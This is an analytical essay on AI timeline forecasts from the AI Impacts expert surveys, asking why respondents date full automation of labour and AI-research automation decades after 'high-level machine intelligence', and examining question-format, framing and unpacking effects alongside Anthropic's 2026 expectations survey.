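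The estimate therefore gives only weak support to the HLMI date. An area such as speech recognition is also more like a task than a job, so if people think about tasks and jobs differently, this method should give a date close to the one for tasks. Even so, respondents can be led to a date for human-level performance without hearing the phrase "high-level machine intelligence", and the typical result is still decades earlier than the FAOL date.

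Forecasts from outside the survey are also closer to the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues compare their results with four other forecasts based on judgement, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, a group of experienced forecasters called Samotsvety, and two individual AI safety researchers. The median years were between 2039 and 2060, although Metaculus had moved from 2039 to 2031 by 2025. All are earlier than any FAOL date in the survey. But these forecasts are for artificial general intelligence or AI that transforms the economy, and neither requires machines to be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

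## AI research dated after machines can do every task

In another reversal, respondents to the AI Impacts survey expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines can do every task, to come before machines can do the job of an AI researcher. AI Impacts pointed this out in its notes on the 2016 results. The reversal is smaller than the one for full automation of labour (FAOL) but harder to explain, because so much of AI research consists of recognisable tasks.

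### The date for AI researchers in each round

The 2016 survey forecasts put the automation of three of the four occupations before HLMI, as the ordering constraint requires. They put only AI research, the respondents' own occupation, after it.

| 2016 round | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Fitted median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 75% | 2027 |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% | 2031 |
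| Surgeon | 30 | 20% | 2053 |
| HLMI | 40 | 10% | 2061 |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% | 2096 to 2140, depending on region |

The first two columns of numbers give the median answer for each question format. The fitted years come from Grace and colleagues' paper on the 2016 round. Asking about a job instead of a task doesn't always produce a later date than the one for HLMI, because the dates for truck drivers, salespeople and surgeons were all earlier.

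The size of the reversal depends on the question format. In the fixed-probabilities format, the date for AI researcher was 10 years later than the date for HLMI at both 10% and 50% probability, and at 90% both were 100 years away. The gap was much wider in the fixed-years format, where the median answers were a 30% chance of HLMI within 40 years and only a 10% chance for AI researcher within 50.

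The fitted dates for AI researcher are later still. Grace and colleagues put them 80 years ahead for respondents who took their first degree in Europe, 109 for those who took it in Asia and 124 for those who took it in North America. The AI researcher date fell about 79 years after the HLMI date in the Asian group and 50 years after it in the North American group. These numbers are as fragile as the FAOL dates, since they come from the same small sample and also depend heavily on the fitted curves. In the same table, the labels of the other three occupations seem to be mixed up, since they don't match the dates in the paper's abstract.

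The Asian group even dated the automation of the AI researcher job about five years after FAOL, which includes that job. The same people answered both questions, so unless some of them skipped one, at least one person's fitted curves must have been in the wrong order. That person's answers may have contradicted each other, or the curve fitting may have produced the wrong order.

By 2023, the median date for surgeon had also become later than the one for HLMI. Grace and colleagues' paper on that round plots all the milestones in order of their median years. HLMI is fifth from the end, in 2047, followed by solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, surgeon, AI researcher and finally FAOL, in 2116. The technology news site VentureBeat reports a wait of 27 years for the mathematics problem, which puts it in 2050. The date for AI researcher was therefore at least three years later than the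 one for HLMI, but less than 69 years later.

AI researcher is the only one of the four occupations whose forecast date was earlier in 2023 than in 2016. Much of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when the trimmed mean wait for AI researcher fell by about 22 years (95% confidence interval 9 to 35), according to Grace and colleagues. The wait fell by 6 years for surgeon and 3 for retail salesperson, and hardly changed for truck driver. The wait for HLMI fell by about 12 years, so on this measure the reversal shrank by roughly nine years. The margin of error on that difference is about 14 years either way, so the reversal may not have shrunk at all.

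The reversal, in which AI research is dated after HLMI, can be no larger than the gap between HLMI and FAOL, provided that the group asked about both AI researcher and FAOL dates AI researcher no later than FAOL. That gap almost halved between 2022 and 2024, and so did the largest possible reversal. The actual reversal could still have stayed the same size if it was well below the maximum.

### Single tasks that come after "every task"

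The forecast for the mathematics problem seems to contradict the HLMI forecast even more clearly than the one for AI researcher does. Respondents estimated when an AI, given a list of long-standing unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, could solve one of them with no further human input. "Every task" should include this one, yet its median year in 2023 was three years later than the median for HLMI.

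It may still be coherent to expect machines to solve a Millennium Prize problem only after HLMI, because HLMI requires machines to do better than human workers, and human workers mostly fail at this task. By 2023, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems, more than twenty years after the Clay Mathematics Institute announced them. Machines could be better than any mathematician and still need several years to solve one. By contrast, mathematicians regularly prove new theorems good enough for a top journal, and respondents did expect machines to do that before HLMI. In 2023 they expected it in 22 years and HLMI in 24. In 2016 they expected it in 43 years and HLMI in 45.

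Three years is also a small difference for a survey in which about 250 people answered the question on each task. If the curve for the mathematics problem rises about as steeply as the one for HLMI, the margin of error could be as much as three years either way.

Most of the people who dated HLMI never saw the mathematics problem. To keep the 2023 survey short, AI Impacts gave each respondent four of the 39 tasks at random, so about a tenth of them saw each task. Of the 250 or so who dated the mathematics problem, about 170 probably dated HLMI as well, and the rest were asked about jobs instead. Some 1,500 others dated HLMI but not the mathematics problem. The three-year gap is therefore mainly a comparison between different people. Anyone who dated both and put the mathematics problem after HLMI probably did so knowingly, since the whole survey took a median of about 16 minutes.

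In 2023 respondents' median year for machines producing a conference-standard machine-learning paper from a one-sentence question fell between 2033 and 2045, before HLMI. They expected machines to be able to do an AI researcher's job after 2050, at least five years later, even though papers are the main product of that job.

### Why the order matters for forecasts

AI researchers' work brings the other milestones closer. If machines can do that work, the remaining milestones may arrive sooner.

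Suppose machines can do AI research from 2060, and the remaining work needed for FAOL would take another 56 years at the present pace, which gives the survey's date of 2116. If automated research made all of that work ten times as fast, it would take less than six years, and FAOL would arrive around 2066. If only half of the work sped up that much, because the other half involves slow steps such as testing surgical robots on patients, it would take about 31 years, and FAOL would arrive around 2091.

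Automating AI research earlier also brings FAOL forward. If machines can do AI research ten years earlier, in 2050, 66 years of work remain at the present pace. At ten times that pace, the work takes under seven years, so FAOL arrives around 2057, about nine years earlier than before.

In the survey's order none of this can help to bring about HLMI, because machines can't do AI research until after HLMI has arrived. Anyone who takes the dates literally has to assume that people do the AI research all the way to HLMI, or at least that people remain better or cheaper at it. A government that relied on this order would also miss a warning sign. It would expect to see machines master everything else first, when the automation of AI research could be what makes the other milestones arrive early. (Some forecasting models start from the automation of AI research for this reason.)

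### Whether the answers on an intelligence explosion fit

AI Impacts asked about this kind of feedback directly. In 2023, each respondent who got this part of the survey answered one of three questions, so about 300 people answered each question.

The first summarised the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Respondents judged how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. The median answer was, narrowly, "about even chance". According to AI Impacts, 47% thought the argument unlikely or quite unlikely to be right, 24% gave it an even chance and 29% thought it likely or quite likely.

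The other two questions took HLMI as given and asked what would follow.

| After HLMI | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress becomes dramatically faster, e.g. by a factor of ten | 20% | 80% |
| Machines become vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

These are median answers. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion overall but gave the possibility substantial weight.

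The low figures for the first two years make sense for someone who thinks that machines can't yet do AI research when HLMI arrives. The feedback would then start later, and a delay of about ten years would fit the much higher figures for thirty years. But that belief conflicts with the definition of HLMI, under which machines can already do every task of AI research. Someone who accepts the definition can also expect little in the first two years, for example because companies may be slow to put the machines to work, or because there may not be enough computer chips to run many of them.

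The thirty-year figure allows a rough test of the FAOL date. The 2023 forecast gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. If HLMI has arrived by then, there is a 60% chance that machines vastly better than humans at all professions will exist by 2077. The overall chance of such machines by 2077 is therefore at least 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. They could do every job, so FAOL must also have at least a 30% chance by 2077. A straight line between the 10% and 50% points of the FAOL forecast gives almost exactly 30% for that year.

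So the answers may be consistent, but only barely, and there are reasons to doubt it. The 30% leaves out every future in which HLMI arrives after 2047 and vastly superior machines still follow by 2077. It would also be odd if machines that are merely better than people at every job were no more probable than machines that are vastly better. The calculation can't settle whether the answers are consistent, because it combines medians with averages, each figure comes from a different group of people, and the real FAOL curve may run somewhat above the straight line. It does suggest that the HLMI date and the answers about what follows HLMI reflect a shared view of the future, while the FAOL date reflects a view in which progress is slower.

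### Do people date their own job late?

AI researcher is the only job in the survey that the respondents do themselves, which may explain its late date. People may overestimate how hard their own work is to automate, because they take pride in it or would rather not imagine losing it. They also know the parts of it that outsiders don't see. An AI researcher may picture a surgeon as someone who cuts and stitches, but knows from experience how much of research is abandoning bad ideas and persuading colleagues. If this inside knowledge explains the late date for AI research, that date could be the more realistic one, and the dates for other people's jobs too early.

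Answers to the write-in question about the last job to be automated give this some support. Grace and colleagues sorted the 2023 answers into the occupational categories of the US Department of Labor. The largest was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, followed by the natural and social sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and arts, entertainment and media with 39. Respondents named jobs close to their own more often than any other kind. But the category also includes mathematicians and ordinary programmers, and respondents had answered a question about AI researchers shortly before, which may have brought such jobs to mind.

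The forecast for surgeons is evidence against this as a complete explanation, because respondents in 2023 put that job after HLMI, and few of them can have been surgeons. The AI-researcher date also moved much earlier between 2022 and 2023, which shows that respondents were willing to revise the forecast for their own job. A proper test would ask both surgeons and AI researchers to date both jobs. If each group put its own job later than the other group did, the effect would be real.

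### Anthropic's survey of workers and its own staff

More recent evidence on people's forecasts about their own jobs comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the expectations of the US public with those of Anthropic's employees. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, the pollster Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and weighted the answers to represent the country, while Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff.

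| Expectation for 2030 | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% of adults | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of the respondent's own work | 5% of workers | over half |
| Average share of their own work that AI will be able to do | 28% | 75% |

When Morning Consult repeated the discovery question with 7,613 adults in September, the share rose to 44%.

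The public's answers don't strictly contradict each other, though at first sight they resemble the AI researchers' answers. Many people expect AI to manage one of the hardest intellectual tasks, and very few expect it to do most of their own job. These figures are shares of people who expect something, not probabilities, and they concern different abilities. A roofer can expect AI to discover a new class of drugs by 2030 and to do almost nothing on a roof, because a single great discovery, unlike HLMI, implies nothing about other tasks. Even a biologist could hold both views, since 80% of a biologist's work includes many things besides discoveries.

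People in technical jobs are a better comparison, because their work is closer to what AI does well. According to TecnoAndroid's Italian report on the survey, *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, US workers in computing, engineering and science expect AI to be able to do 33% of their own work by 2030, and the regular AI users among them expect 40%. Both figures are only moderately above the 28% for all workers. Among all Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expect it to manage at least seven of eight listed tasks by then, ranging from routine emails to the Nobel-level discovery. These results are consistent with people being more cautious about their own job than about a list of tasks, but roofers and programmers alike may also do many things that are not on the list.

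Anthropic's staff are the group in this survey most like AI Impacts' respondents, and they don't seem to give late dates for their own jobs. On average they expect AI to be able to do three quarters of their work within about four years. This would be surprising if people who build AI systems generally gave late dates for their own jobs. But not all of the staff are researchers, people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join such a company, and three quarters of a job is not the whole job. NDTV also reports that 95% of them expect Anthropic to employ more people within a year, so they don't appear to think that AI is about to make them redundant.

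Anthropic designed the study and sells one of the products in question. As TecnoAndroid notes, the value of an AI company depends heavily on what people expect AI to do. This gives Anthropic and its staff a reason to favour high numbers. This conflict of interest is less of a concern for the public's answers because Morning Consult collected them.

Another Anthropic study asked about 9,700 Claude users about their work. The New Indian Express reported in *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most of their work within a year* that over a third thought AI would be able to complete most or nearly all of their tasks within twelve months. People with at least 15 years of experience gave AI a smaller share of their tasks than people in their first year of work did, by about ten percentage points. Respondents worried more about junior colleagues losing their jobs than about losing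 their own.

This fits the idea that people underestimate the threat to their own jobs, but it could also be accurate. Beginners often get the routine work, which machines can take over most easily. NDTV mentions a separate report in which Anthropic says the share of junior people among its technical hires has fallen sharply as AI agents take on more work.

### How much AI research machines did in 2026

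Some of Anthropic's figures concern work its staff already do with AI. TecnoAndroid reports that Anthropic's engineers tripled their output of lines of code within a month after coding agents arrived. For tasks that suit AI, such as drafting an email or summarising a document, 59% of the staff say AI cuts the time they need to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work.

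These are the company's reports about itself, and they measure something much weaker than the AI-researcher milestone, which requires a machine to do the entire job unaided. Tripling the lines of code does not triple the amount of research, and the engineers still work with the agents. The people doing the work also estimated the time savings themselves, for the kind of task where AI helps most.

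The question closest to research was whether AI can design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. In August 2026, about a quarter of the staff thought it already could, roughly the same share as the US public. But nine in ten of the staff expected AI to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public.

If the staff are right, machines will be able to do something like the machine-learning paper task at least six years before the earliest median date consistent with the 2023 survey. Respondents' date for the AI-researcher job, which is after 2050, would then look too late as well. How much too late depends on how long the rest of the job takes to automate once machines can run a study. One good study by a machine would be little help in estimating that, because researchers also have to decide which studies are worth running.

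## Why the answers might differ

In their paper on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why researchers date full automation of labour (FAOL) so much later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). If the two terms refer to the same event, they say, the difference would seem to be a framing effect, meaning that the wording or format of the question changed the answers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that after the 2024 round the authors still find it unclear why the gap is so large, and think that the different definitions and ways of asking may contribute.

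Calling the gap a framing effect doesn't explain which difference between the questions caused it. The cause can't be something that delays every answer about jobs, since respondents in 2016 gave earlier dates for three of the four occupations than for HLMI. It also has to be strong enough to cut the probability to about a third.

Random assignment should have given both groups about the same share of careless people, so carelessness alone can't explain the gap. Something in the questions must shift answers in one direction.

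### A disruption to science

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. Respondents who got the FAOL question could allow for a world war or an economic collapse and so give a later date. If this explains the gap, the two groups agree about the technology, and the gap should disappear once both questions include the assumption.

The raw averages allow a calculation of how likely such a disruption would have to be. Let h be the probability of HLMI by some date if there is no disruption, f the probability of FAOL by the same date, and d the probability of a disruption before then. If HLMI implies FAOL, then

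f ≥ (1 − d) · h, and therefore d ≥ 1 − f/h.

With the 2023 averages for the next ten years, 18.3% and 6.0%, d would have to be at least 67%. Researchers would have to think a serious setback to science within a decade is about twice as likely as not. The averages for 20 years give a minimum of 65%.

Nothing else in the survey suggests that the respondents are so pessimistic. In 2023, their average probabilities for AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power were all below 20%. The disruption could be milder, but it would have to hold back AI for decades, which the COVID-19 pandemic did not do.

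The answers about truck drivers are stronger evidence, because that question did not rule out disruptions either. In 2016 the median answer was a 75% chance that truck driving would be fully automatable within 20 years, which leaves at most 25% for everything that could prevent it, including disruptions. The median answers for HLMI and FAOL within the same 20 years were 10% and 0.01%. A disruption could explain that difference only if it were almost certain. To be consistent with the truck driver answers, it would have to come after machines can drive trucks and before they can do the remaining jobs, all within 20 years. A few careful readers may have allowed for disruptions in their FAOL dates, but the missing assumption can't account for much of the gap.

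### Adoption instead of feasibility

"Full automation of labour" (FAOL) sounds like an economy in which nobody works, while "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) sounds like a property of a machine. Respondents may have based their HLMI dates on what machines could do and their FAOL dates on what employers would let machines do. The gap between the dates would then be the time that researchers expect employers, customers and lawmakers to take to accept automation.

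AI Impacts tested its questions by having people take the survey while saying aloud what they thought the questions meant. Afterward, the survey team thought respondents might be using the adoption reading, but it offered this as an impression and did not say how many test respondents had done so. At least one published review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, contains the same misreading.

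But in the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts told the FAOL group twice, and the HLMI group only once, to think about feasibility and not adoption. The FAOL group saw the instruction in the definition of an automatable occupation and again when asked for a job likely to be among the last to be automated.

A lag of more than half a century also seems too long for machines that are better and cheaper than people. A company that automated everything except its chief executive would have to wait for that one person's decisions, and a competitor with a machine in charge could overtake it. However, FAOL covers every occupation, so a single exception is enough to delay it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, wrote in *AI Impacts Survey* that the contrast between the two dates "makes no sense", but suggested that respondents may expect humans to bar AI from at least one job. If the law allowed only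 people to be judges, FAOL in the adoption sense would not happen, however many other jobs machines took over. Under this reading, a lag of 69 years is not absurd, and FAOL might never happen.

Readers can check this because the anonymised 2023 answers are public. If many respondents had protected professions in mind, "never" and extremely large numbers should be much more common in answers about FAOL than in answers about HLMI, and rare in answers about truck drivers.

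Two other results are evidence against slow adoption as the main cause. First, respondents also expected AI researchers' jobs to be automated after HLMI, even though AI companies and universities are among the employers least likely to hesitate before using AI. Second, the gap between HLMI and FAOL almost halved between 2022 and 2024, while FAOL remained about four times as far away as HLMI. If respondents thought that society needs about 70 years to adopt a finished technology, the gap should have stayed about the same as they became more optimistic about the technology. FAOL therefore looks more like a harder target than like HLMI plus a fixed delay, although FAOL dates are too noisy for three survey rounds to prove it.

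### Narrow tasks and open-ended jobs

Respondents may have read "task" narrowly, as purely mental work or as a bounded piece of work with a clear test of success. Either reading allows HLMI to come long before FAOL. The survey team's question testing suggested the first reading, because some people included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks.

Physical work can't fully explain why the dates differ. Truck driving and surgery both involve a lot of it, and in 2016 respondents expected machines to be able to do both jobs before HLMI. In 2023 respondents also gave dates before HLMI for narrow tasks in the AI Impacts survey such as folding laundry, assembling LEGO sets, running a five-kilometre race on two legs and installing the wiring in a house. The job of AI researcher, which involves very little physical work, came later than all of these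 tasks. Of the five largest categories of jobs that people named as likely to be among the last to be automated, only healthcare involves much manual work.

A few respondents may still have had in mind a manual job that is especially hard to automate. A plumber working in old houses, for example, has to reach into spaces that differ from house to house, and one job like that is enough to delay FAOL.

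The idea that respondents separate bounded tasks from open-ended jobs fits the results much better. A truck driver's or salesperson's work breaks down fairly easily into tasks with clear outcomes, but a researcher's or manager's doesn't. Management was the fourth-largest category among the jobs people named as the last to be automated. Someone who sees writing a machine-learning paper as a task, but being an AI researcher as more than a set of tasks, would also expect AI to write the paper before HLMI and to do the job after it, as respondents did in 2023.

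Part of the difference between the dates for the paper and the job may come from the standards AI Impacts set. A narrow task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year, whatever the cost. That is easier to meet, even for the same work, than the standard for occupations, which requires machines to be better and cheaper than people. HLMI and FAOL both use the stricter standard, so this doesn't affect the comparison between them.

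A narrow idea of "task" explains the length of the gap less well. Once machines do every bounded task better than people, including those in AI research, people would have powerful help with whatever remains. Mowshowitz asks what respondents think 2048 or 2057 would look like if HLMI arrived in 2047. Their dates leave two human generations in which AI does AI research better and more cheaply than people, yet he suspects they imagine the world still developing at its normal pace. If he is right, respondents put the milestones in the wrong order because they think of "task" narrowly, and put them so far apart because they don't consider what HLMI would do to later progress.

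### The examples that came before the question

People who are unsure what "every job" includes may take the examples they have just seen as typical. In 2023, respondents gave later dates for automating the jobs of surgeon and AI researcher than for any of the 39 narrow tasks. If the FAOL group had just thought about hard jobs and the HLMI group about easy tasks, the FAOL group would have started from much later dates.

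In the 2022 survey, the narrow tasks can't have made HLMI look easy, because respondents had already given their dates for HLMI when they reached the tasks. AI Impacts put the HLMI question in the first of the questionnaire's seven parts and the tasks in the fifth. It says it has kept the questions almost identical in every round. If that includes their order, the examples can only have influenced the dates for FAOL.

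If respondents saw the tasks after the HLMI question, the public 2023 answers also can't show whether seeing examples first changes people's dates for HLMI. Respondents got different tasks, but those with harder tasks should not have given later dates, even if examples strongly influence the answers that follow them.

On the FAOL side there is something to explain. These are the median answers that AI Impacts reports for the fixed-probabilities format in 2016:

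| Years until a given chance | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 |
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Job named as among the last | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| FAOL | 50 | 90 | 200 |

The FAOL dates are almost the same as the dates respondents gave for the job they had just named themselves, and much later than the dates they gave for truck drivers and salespeople. If the examples influenced the FAOL answer, the influence came from the hardest example rather than the average of them.

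A careful forecaster would also reason this way, because all jobs become automatable when the last one does. We therefore can't tell from the match whether the prompt changed anyone's mind or only helped people be consistent. It didn't make everyone consistent. At 50% probability, the median for FAOL is ten years earlier than the median for the named job, so unless some people skipped a question, at least one person gave an earlier date for all jobs than for the named job. The HLMI group had no similar prompt, since AI Impacts never asked them to name a task likely to be among the last automated.

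AI Impacts has tested the effect of adding an example elsewhere in the survey. In 2023, everyone asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research saw four examples of such research, and half also saw a fifth, about bias. Grace and colleagues found that the fifth example made no difference. But that question asks for an opinion on a familiar subject, and adding a fifth example is a much smaller change than asking people to think of the hardest job in the world just before they give a date for all jobs.

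### Overrating events with many parts

"Every task" and "every job" both describe conjunctions, events that happen only if many separate things are all true. People tend to overestimate how likely such events are. In an experiment reported in Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), participants could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red. Most people preferred the seven draws, although that bet wins 48% of the time (0.9⁷) and the single draw wins 50%. The usual explanation is that people start from the 90% and adjust down too little.

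A forecaster could make the same mistake about HLMI by assuming that if machines will probably be able to do each task within 30 years, they will probably be able to do all of them by then. Forecasters could also make this mistake about jobs, so it can explain the gap only if something corrected it in the FAOL group.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) suggests a possible reason. They found that people judge an event more probable when its description is "unpacked" into the different ways it can happen. One group of participants estimated, on average, a 58% probability that a death in the United States was due to natural causes. Another group gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes. Their averages were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%, even though the three categories together cover exactly the natural causes.

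FAOL won't arrive by 2043 if machines still can't take over surgery, AI research or some other job. By asking about such jobs one at a time, AI Impacts listed several ways FAOL could fail to arrive, which should make it seem less probable. The HLMI group got no list of hard tasks and may have kept the usual overestimate of HLMI's probability.

The gap between the answers is about the size that unpacking would produce. In the raw 2023 averages, the probability that the milestone has not arrived within 20 years is 65.3% for HLMI and 87.7% for FAOL, which is 1.34 times as high. In Tversky and Koehler's example, listing the causes multiplied the estimate by 1.26. The match may be a coincidence, but the roughly threefold difference in the probability of arrival, which looks enormous, corresponds to an ordinary unpacking effect on the probability of non-arrival.

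The survey contains a similar result about extinction risk. In 2023 some respondents estimated the probability that AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, and others estimated the probability that this will happen because humans can't control AI. The second outcome is narrower, so it can't be more probable, but Mowshowitz points out that it got the higher average, 19.4% against 16.2%. He wonders whether this is a conjunction fallacy, in which people find a detailed story more probable than the general claim that covers it. The wording made a route to catastrophe easier to imagine here and obstacles to automation easier to imagine in the FAOL block, and both times the estimates shifted in that direction.

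The comparison with the psychology experiments is loose because marbles are independent and AI milestones are not. Suppose someone gives each of three hard jobs a 50% chance of being automatable within 20 years. If the three depend on separate breakthroughs, the chance for all of them is 12.5%, but if one breakthrough would make all three automatable, it is 50%. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. The FAOL answers may therefore correct the HLMI answers, or they may overcorrect because respondents treated every obstacle as separate.

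A modest misjudgement of probability can also shift a date by more than half a century. If ten tasks are independent and have the same forecast, the chance that AI can do all ten reaches 50% only in the year when the chance for each reaches 93%, because 0.93¹⁰ is about 0.5. In 2016 the median respondent put HLMI at 50% after 40 years and at 90% after 100. If each task had a curve like that, someone who forgot that AI must be able to do all ten would answer 40 years when the right answer was over 100. This may be one reason the gap looks so much larger in years than in the probability of failure.

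Finally, Tversky and Koehler's list covered every natural cause of death, but in the FAOL block respondents see only four occupations, two of them fairly easy to automate, and name a fifth themselves. We can't learn from experiments on marbles or causes of death how strongly such a partial list affects forecasts of technology.

### Reluctance to hand over every decision

Full automation of labor (FAOL) would include the jobs of managers, generals and ministers. Some researchers see AI as a tool that people will always direct, and they may put FAOL far into the future because they don't want to accept this implication.

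The surveys show signs of this attitude. In 2016, 74 people described what they thought were the most important misunderstandings behind public concern about AI. AI Impacts classed 11 of the answers as the belief that AI will control us or conflict with us, and 7 as the expectation that humans will become obsolete. In 2023, respondents judged how likely it was that some advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median answer below "even chance".

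However, most respondents are willing to consider losing control. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round 51% gave at least a 10% chance to AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The explanation also fits the HLMI question poorly, because "every task" includes governing a country and running a company. People who dislike that idea should have dated HLMI late as well, unless they didn't think of governing as a task, in which case the narrow reading explains most of the difference. The explanation also doesn't account for the answers about AI researchers, who have little authority over anyone.

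### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The narrow reading of "task" and the prompt to think of a hard job fit the evidence best. They could both be right, since a narrow reading makes HLMI look easier and a hard example makes FAOL look more difficult. More rounds of the same survey won't show how much each contributes, because AI Impacts keeps the wording fixed in order to measure changes over time. It would take new versions of the questions, given to random groups:

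| Change to the survey | What it would support if the gap shrank |
|---|---|
| Add the assumption about undisrupted science to the FAOL question | Fear of disruption |
| Say that FAOL counts as reached even if every employer still prefers people | Adoption reading |
| Say that "task" includes physical work | Mental reading of "task" |
| Say that doing a whole job for years counts as one task | Bounded reading of "task" |
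| Ask about FAOL without any questions on particular jobs first | Influence of examples, or unpacking |
| Ask for one of the last tasks before asking about HLMI | Unpacking |
| Leave out jobs with authority over other people | Reluctance to hand over decisions |

Two of these changes would work best together. Two groups would date HLMI, one of them after naming a very hard task, and two other groups would date FAOL, one of them after naming a very hard job. If the prompt causes the gap between HLMI and FAOL dates, the two groups with a prompt should give similar dates, and so should the two without. If the words "task" and "job" cause it, the HLMI dates should stay earlier than the FAOL dates with or without the prompt.

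The most direct experiment would ask each person both questions in random order. The first answers would repeat the existing survey, and the second would show whether people notice the conflict. People may adjust their second answer to look consistent, so the survey would also have to ask those who still date FAOL later to name a job that machines could not do even if they could do every task. The answer "judge, because the law requires a person" would suggest that the respondent was thinking about adoption, "plumber" that they took "tasks" to mean mental tasks, and "headteacher" that they had open-ended responsibility in mind. Mowshowitz asked for similar clarifying questions, including what researchers think a world with fully automated labour would look like.

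These experiments would be fairly cheap. Suppose a new version of the FAOL question halved the gap at 20 years, from 22.4 to 11.2 percentage points. With about 180 people per version, a survey would have a four in five chance of detecting the change, even if their answers were spread as widely as possible. At the $50 per person that AI Impacts offered in 2023, each version would cost $9,000. According to the write-up of the 2024 results, the reason for the gap is still unclear, which suggests that nobody has yet run a decisive test.

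The 2022 questionnaire may already have collected some evidence. Both blocks ended with optional boxes where respondents could explain how they had interpreted the questions and which considerations had been important. Only some respondents will have filled them in, probably the more thoughtful ones. But if the FAOL group often wrote about laws and customers, or the HLMI group about benchmarks, that would show which experiment to run first.

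## What inconsistent answers show about expert judgement

The dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) may conflict because of how people read "task" and "job", so the conflict isn't a reliable test of how well AI researchers forecast. The AI Impacts survey also contains an inconsistency that definitions can't explain. Researchers who dated HLMI in the fixed-years format put it twice as far away as those who dated it in the fixed-probabilities format.

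### One event, two dates

In 2023 the aggregate forecast for HLMI reached 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities format and after 34 years in the fixed-years format. Both groups used the same definition of HLMI and assumed that science would continue undisrupted. Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-years format also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022.

The fitted curves aren't the cause, because the difference is just as large in the raw answers. These are the 2023 medians from Adamczewski:

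| | Fixed-probabilities format | Fixed-years format |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | after 5 years | after 10 years |
| 50% chance of HLMI | after 20 years | after 40 years |
| 10% chance of FAOL | after 40 years | after 50 years |

Adamczewski points out that a median number of years can be compared with a median probability because both give the same curve. If half of a group puts the 50% point within 20 years, half of the group gives at least a 50% chance for 20 years. The fixed-years group's median probability of HLMI within 20 years should therefore have been 50%, but it was 30%. More than 800 people answered in each format, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

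The effect also appears for a much nearer milestone. In the fixed-probabilities format, about 85% of respondents gave machines at least a 50% chance of being able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. In the fixed-years format, the median probability for 2043 was 50%, and a quarter of respondents gave 30% or less. At least a tenth of all respondents, and perhaps a third, would have been on the other side of 50% if they had received the other format.

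One possible reason is that each format makes a different answer easy. When the question gives the years, someone with no clear view of a technology can write a low percentage next to each one. When it gives the probabilities, the same person has to name a number of years for 50% and another for 90%, and round numbers such as 20 and 50 come to mind first. Expertise in AI evidently doesn't remove the effect, which AI Impacts had also seen before the 2016 survey when it tested the questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

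### Which format deserves more trust

Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, provide some evidence on which format to prefer. They recruited 1,147 people online and asked them in several surveys to forecast quantities, such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate on a certain day. In one format, participants gave the values they thought the result had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. In the other, they divided 100% among ranges of values. The first corresponds to AI Impacts' fixed-probabilities format and the second to its fixed-years format.

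People who forecast well in the first survey also tended to forecast well in the last, more so with fixed probabilities (a correlation of 0.58) than with fixed values (0.26). Accuracy in the surveys in between explained 66% of the variation in accuracy in the first and last surveys with fixed probabilities, and 17% with fixed values.

Fixed probabilities are therefore better for finding out who forecasts well, but that doesn't make the forecasts more accurate, since they can be consistently wrong in the same direction. Part of the difference may also come from the scoring. When Zhu and colleagues simulated the two formats, good and bad forecasters got similar scores in the fixed-values format when outcomes were unsurprising. The results also concern quantities with a familiar range, which HLMI doesn't have. They are therefore a weak reason to prefer 17 years to 34.

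### Odds instead of percentages

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found that question format had a far larger effect on estimates of extinction risk. It asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity will go extinct by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, FRI asked people from the same sample to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median was 1 in 15 million.

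| Extinction by 2100 | Percentage | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

Since 5% is 1 in 20, the first estimate fell by a factor of 750,000. But before asking for odds, FRI also showed people ten examples, including a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn becomes US president. These examples may have influenced the answers as much as the odds format did. People tend to stay between 1% and 99% when they see percentages, but reading about lightning gives them a reason to consider odds of one in hundreds of thousands.

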